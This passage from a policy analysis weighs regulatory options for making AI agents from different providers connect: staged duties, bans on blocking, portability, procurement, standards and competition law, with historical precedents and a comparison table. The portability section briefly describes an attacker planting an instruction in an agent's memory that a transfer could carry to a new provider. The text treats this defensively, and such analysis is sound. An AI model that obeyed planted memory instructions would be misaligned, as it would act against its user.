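Regulators might also have done better to wait with instant messaging. When AOL merged with Time Warner in 2001, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred it from offering advanced features such as video messaging until its service worked with a competitor's. AOL was the clear leader and looked hard to displace. By August 2003, its competitors had gained so much ground that the FCC lifted the condition.

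AT&T's telephone monopoly suggests the opposite lesson. It was decades old when the FCC ruled in the 1968 *Carterfone* case that AT&T couldn't ban customers' devices that didn't harm the network. AT&T responded by making customers connect them through a protective device it supplied. In the second half of the 1970s, a public registration programme with published technical standards replaced that requirement, and independent companies sold answering machines and modems in large numbers. The EU's messaging duty also came late, and so far it has brought two start-ups onto WhatsApp.

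These four cases were hand-picked, and none involves agents, but they suggest that a rule's content matters at least as much as when it is adopted. The OSI rule failed because it specified the wrong protocol, and *Carterfone* took years to have its full effect because the incumbent controlled the safety conditions.

Waiting for proof that agent providers are entrenched could mean a long delay. The European Commission has to review the DMA only every three years, and the next review is due in 2029. In the U.S., Senator Warner first introduced a version of the Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025) in 2019, and Congress still hasn't passed it. Faveri and colleagues give governments a five-year roadmap for AI interoperability, with systems for verification and trust arriving between the second and fourth years.

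Lawmakers could shorten the wait by passing a duty now and starting it later. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the ACCESS Act would take effect only once the FTC had issued its rules, so a reluctant agency could stall it indefinitely. The U.S. Senate draft of the AI AGENT Act would instead take effect after a year, even without rules. Goodman thinks the Act's technical prerequisites aren't in place yet, so that deadline looks risky. For an agent-to-agent duty, a better trigger might be a common protocol that has stayed stable for a year, plus published tests of attacks between strangers' agents.

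### The alternatives

Pattison and colleagues would make platforms justify blocking a user's agent. Preventing fraud or limiting server load could qualify as a reason, but protecting a market position couldn't. Platforms told the team that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times a person's traffic. Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already treat some secret blocking as deception, though courts have recently struck down major FTC rules. They see disclosure requirements as the most plausible legislation.

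Their argument rests on access that a user already has, so it doesn't cover provider B, which has no account with provider A. A ban on discrimination between agents could go further. An airline that took bookings from some outside agents would need a reason to refuse others. But an airline that refused all outside agents would comply, so the ban would add less exposure than a duty to connect and also provide less access.

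Portability would let the traveller take her agent's memory and settings to a competitor. Bostoen and Krämer would include the agent's replies as well as her prompts. They acknowledge that a competitor could use the replies for distillation, which means training a model on another model's output to catch up cheaply. They see no sensible way to transfer what a model has learned about her when that is stored in its billions of parameters. The DMA's portability right would cover only designated agents, whereas the one in the EU's general privacy law applies to every provider. Gatekeepers have interpreted the DMA's "continuous and real-time" access as daily downloads for a limited period.

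Portability creates no standing connection for an attacker to use. But if an attacker has planted an instruction in the old agent's memory, the transfer could carry it to the new one, so the new provider should treat the imported file as untrusted.

Public procurement is milder still, because it binds only companies that want the contract. Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google.org funded, count it as part of a government's "power of the purse", along with taxes and research grants. A ministry could buy only agents that accept tasks from other suppliers' agents, and state in the contract who pays for mistakes. The OSI episode also involved a procurement rule, and it shows that the rest of the market doesn't always follow government buyers.

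The Agentic AI Foundation relies on voluntary standards, which make connecting easier but leave each company free to refuse. Competition law can override a refusal, and ICLE values competition law because its open-ended standards adapt as technology changes, though slowly. It is weaker in the United States, where, as Pattison and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies generally have no duty to help competitors. A platform would be more exposed to liability if it redesigned its interface solely to shut agents out. European authorities have more room to act, as their interim orders on WhatsApp showed.

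Finally, governments could impose no agent-to-agent duty. This is close to the Commission's current position on standalone agents. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* reports that the Commission examined possible bottlenecks in AI services in its April 2026 review and concluded that the Act needed no amendment. ICLE also favours restraint. Marro and Torr expect agents to connect closed systems regardless, which would leave users with improvised connections and few safeguards.

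The table compares these options with today's situation. Entries marked E rest at least partly on evidence from agents or earlier rules, and those marked R rest on reasoning alone.

| Option | Competition gain | Added exposure | Clarity of responsibility | Ease of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on all providers | Potentially large (R) | High (R) | Poor without a refund rule (R) | Very hard (R) |
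| Staged duty on the largest providers | Moderate (R) | Low at first, then rising (R) | Better if each stage assigns losses (R) | Hard, since formal compliance may change little (E) |
| Ban on unjustified blocking or discrimination | Moderate (R) | Low to moderate (R) | Fairly clear when an agent uses its user's account (R) | Hard, since motives are mixed (E) |
| Portability of memory and settings | Small to moderate (R) | Low (R) | Little change (R) | Moderate, though gatekeepers read the duty narrowly (E) |
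| Public procurement | Small (E) | Low (R) | Good, through contracts (R) | Mixed (E) |
| Voluntary standards | Small where a company wants to refuse (E) | Low while companies choose partners (R) | Good, if contracts cover it (R) | Nothing to enforce |
| Competition law | Moderate, case by case (E) | Low (R) | Little change (R) | Quick for interim orders in Europe (E), weak in the US (R) |
| Leaving the matter alone | None beyond what the market supplies | None from the law, but workarounds continue (E) | Unclear, as now (E) | Nothing to enforce |
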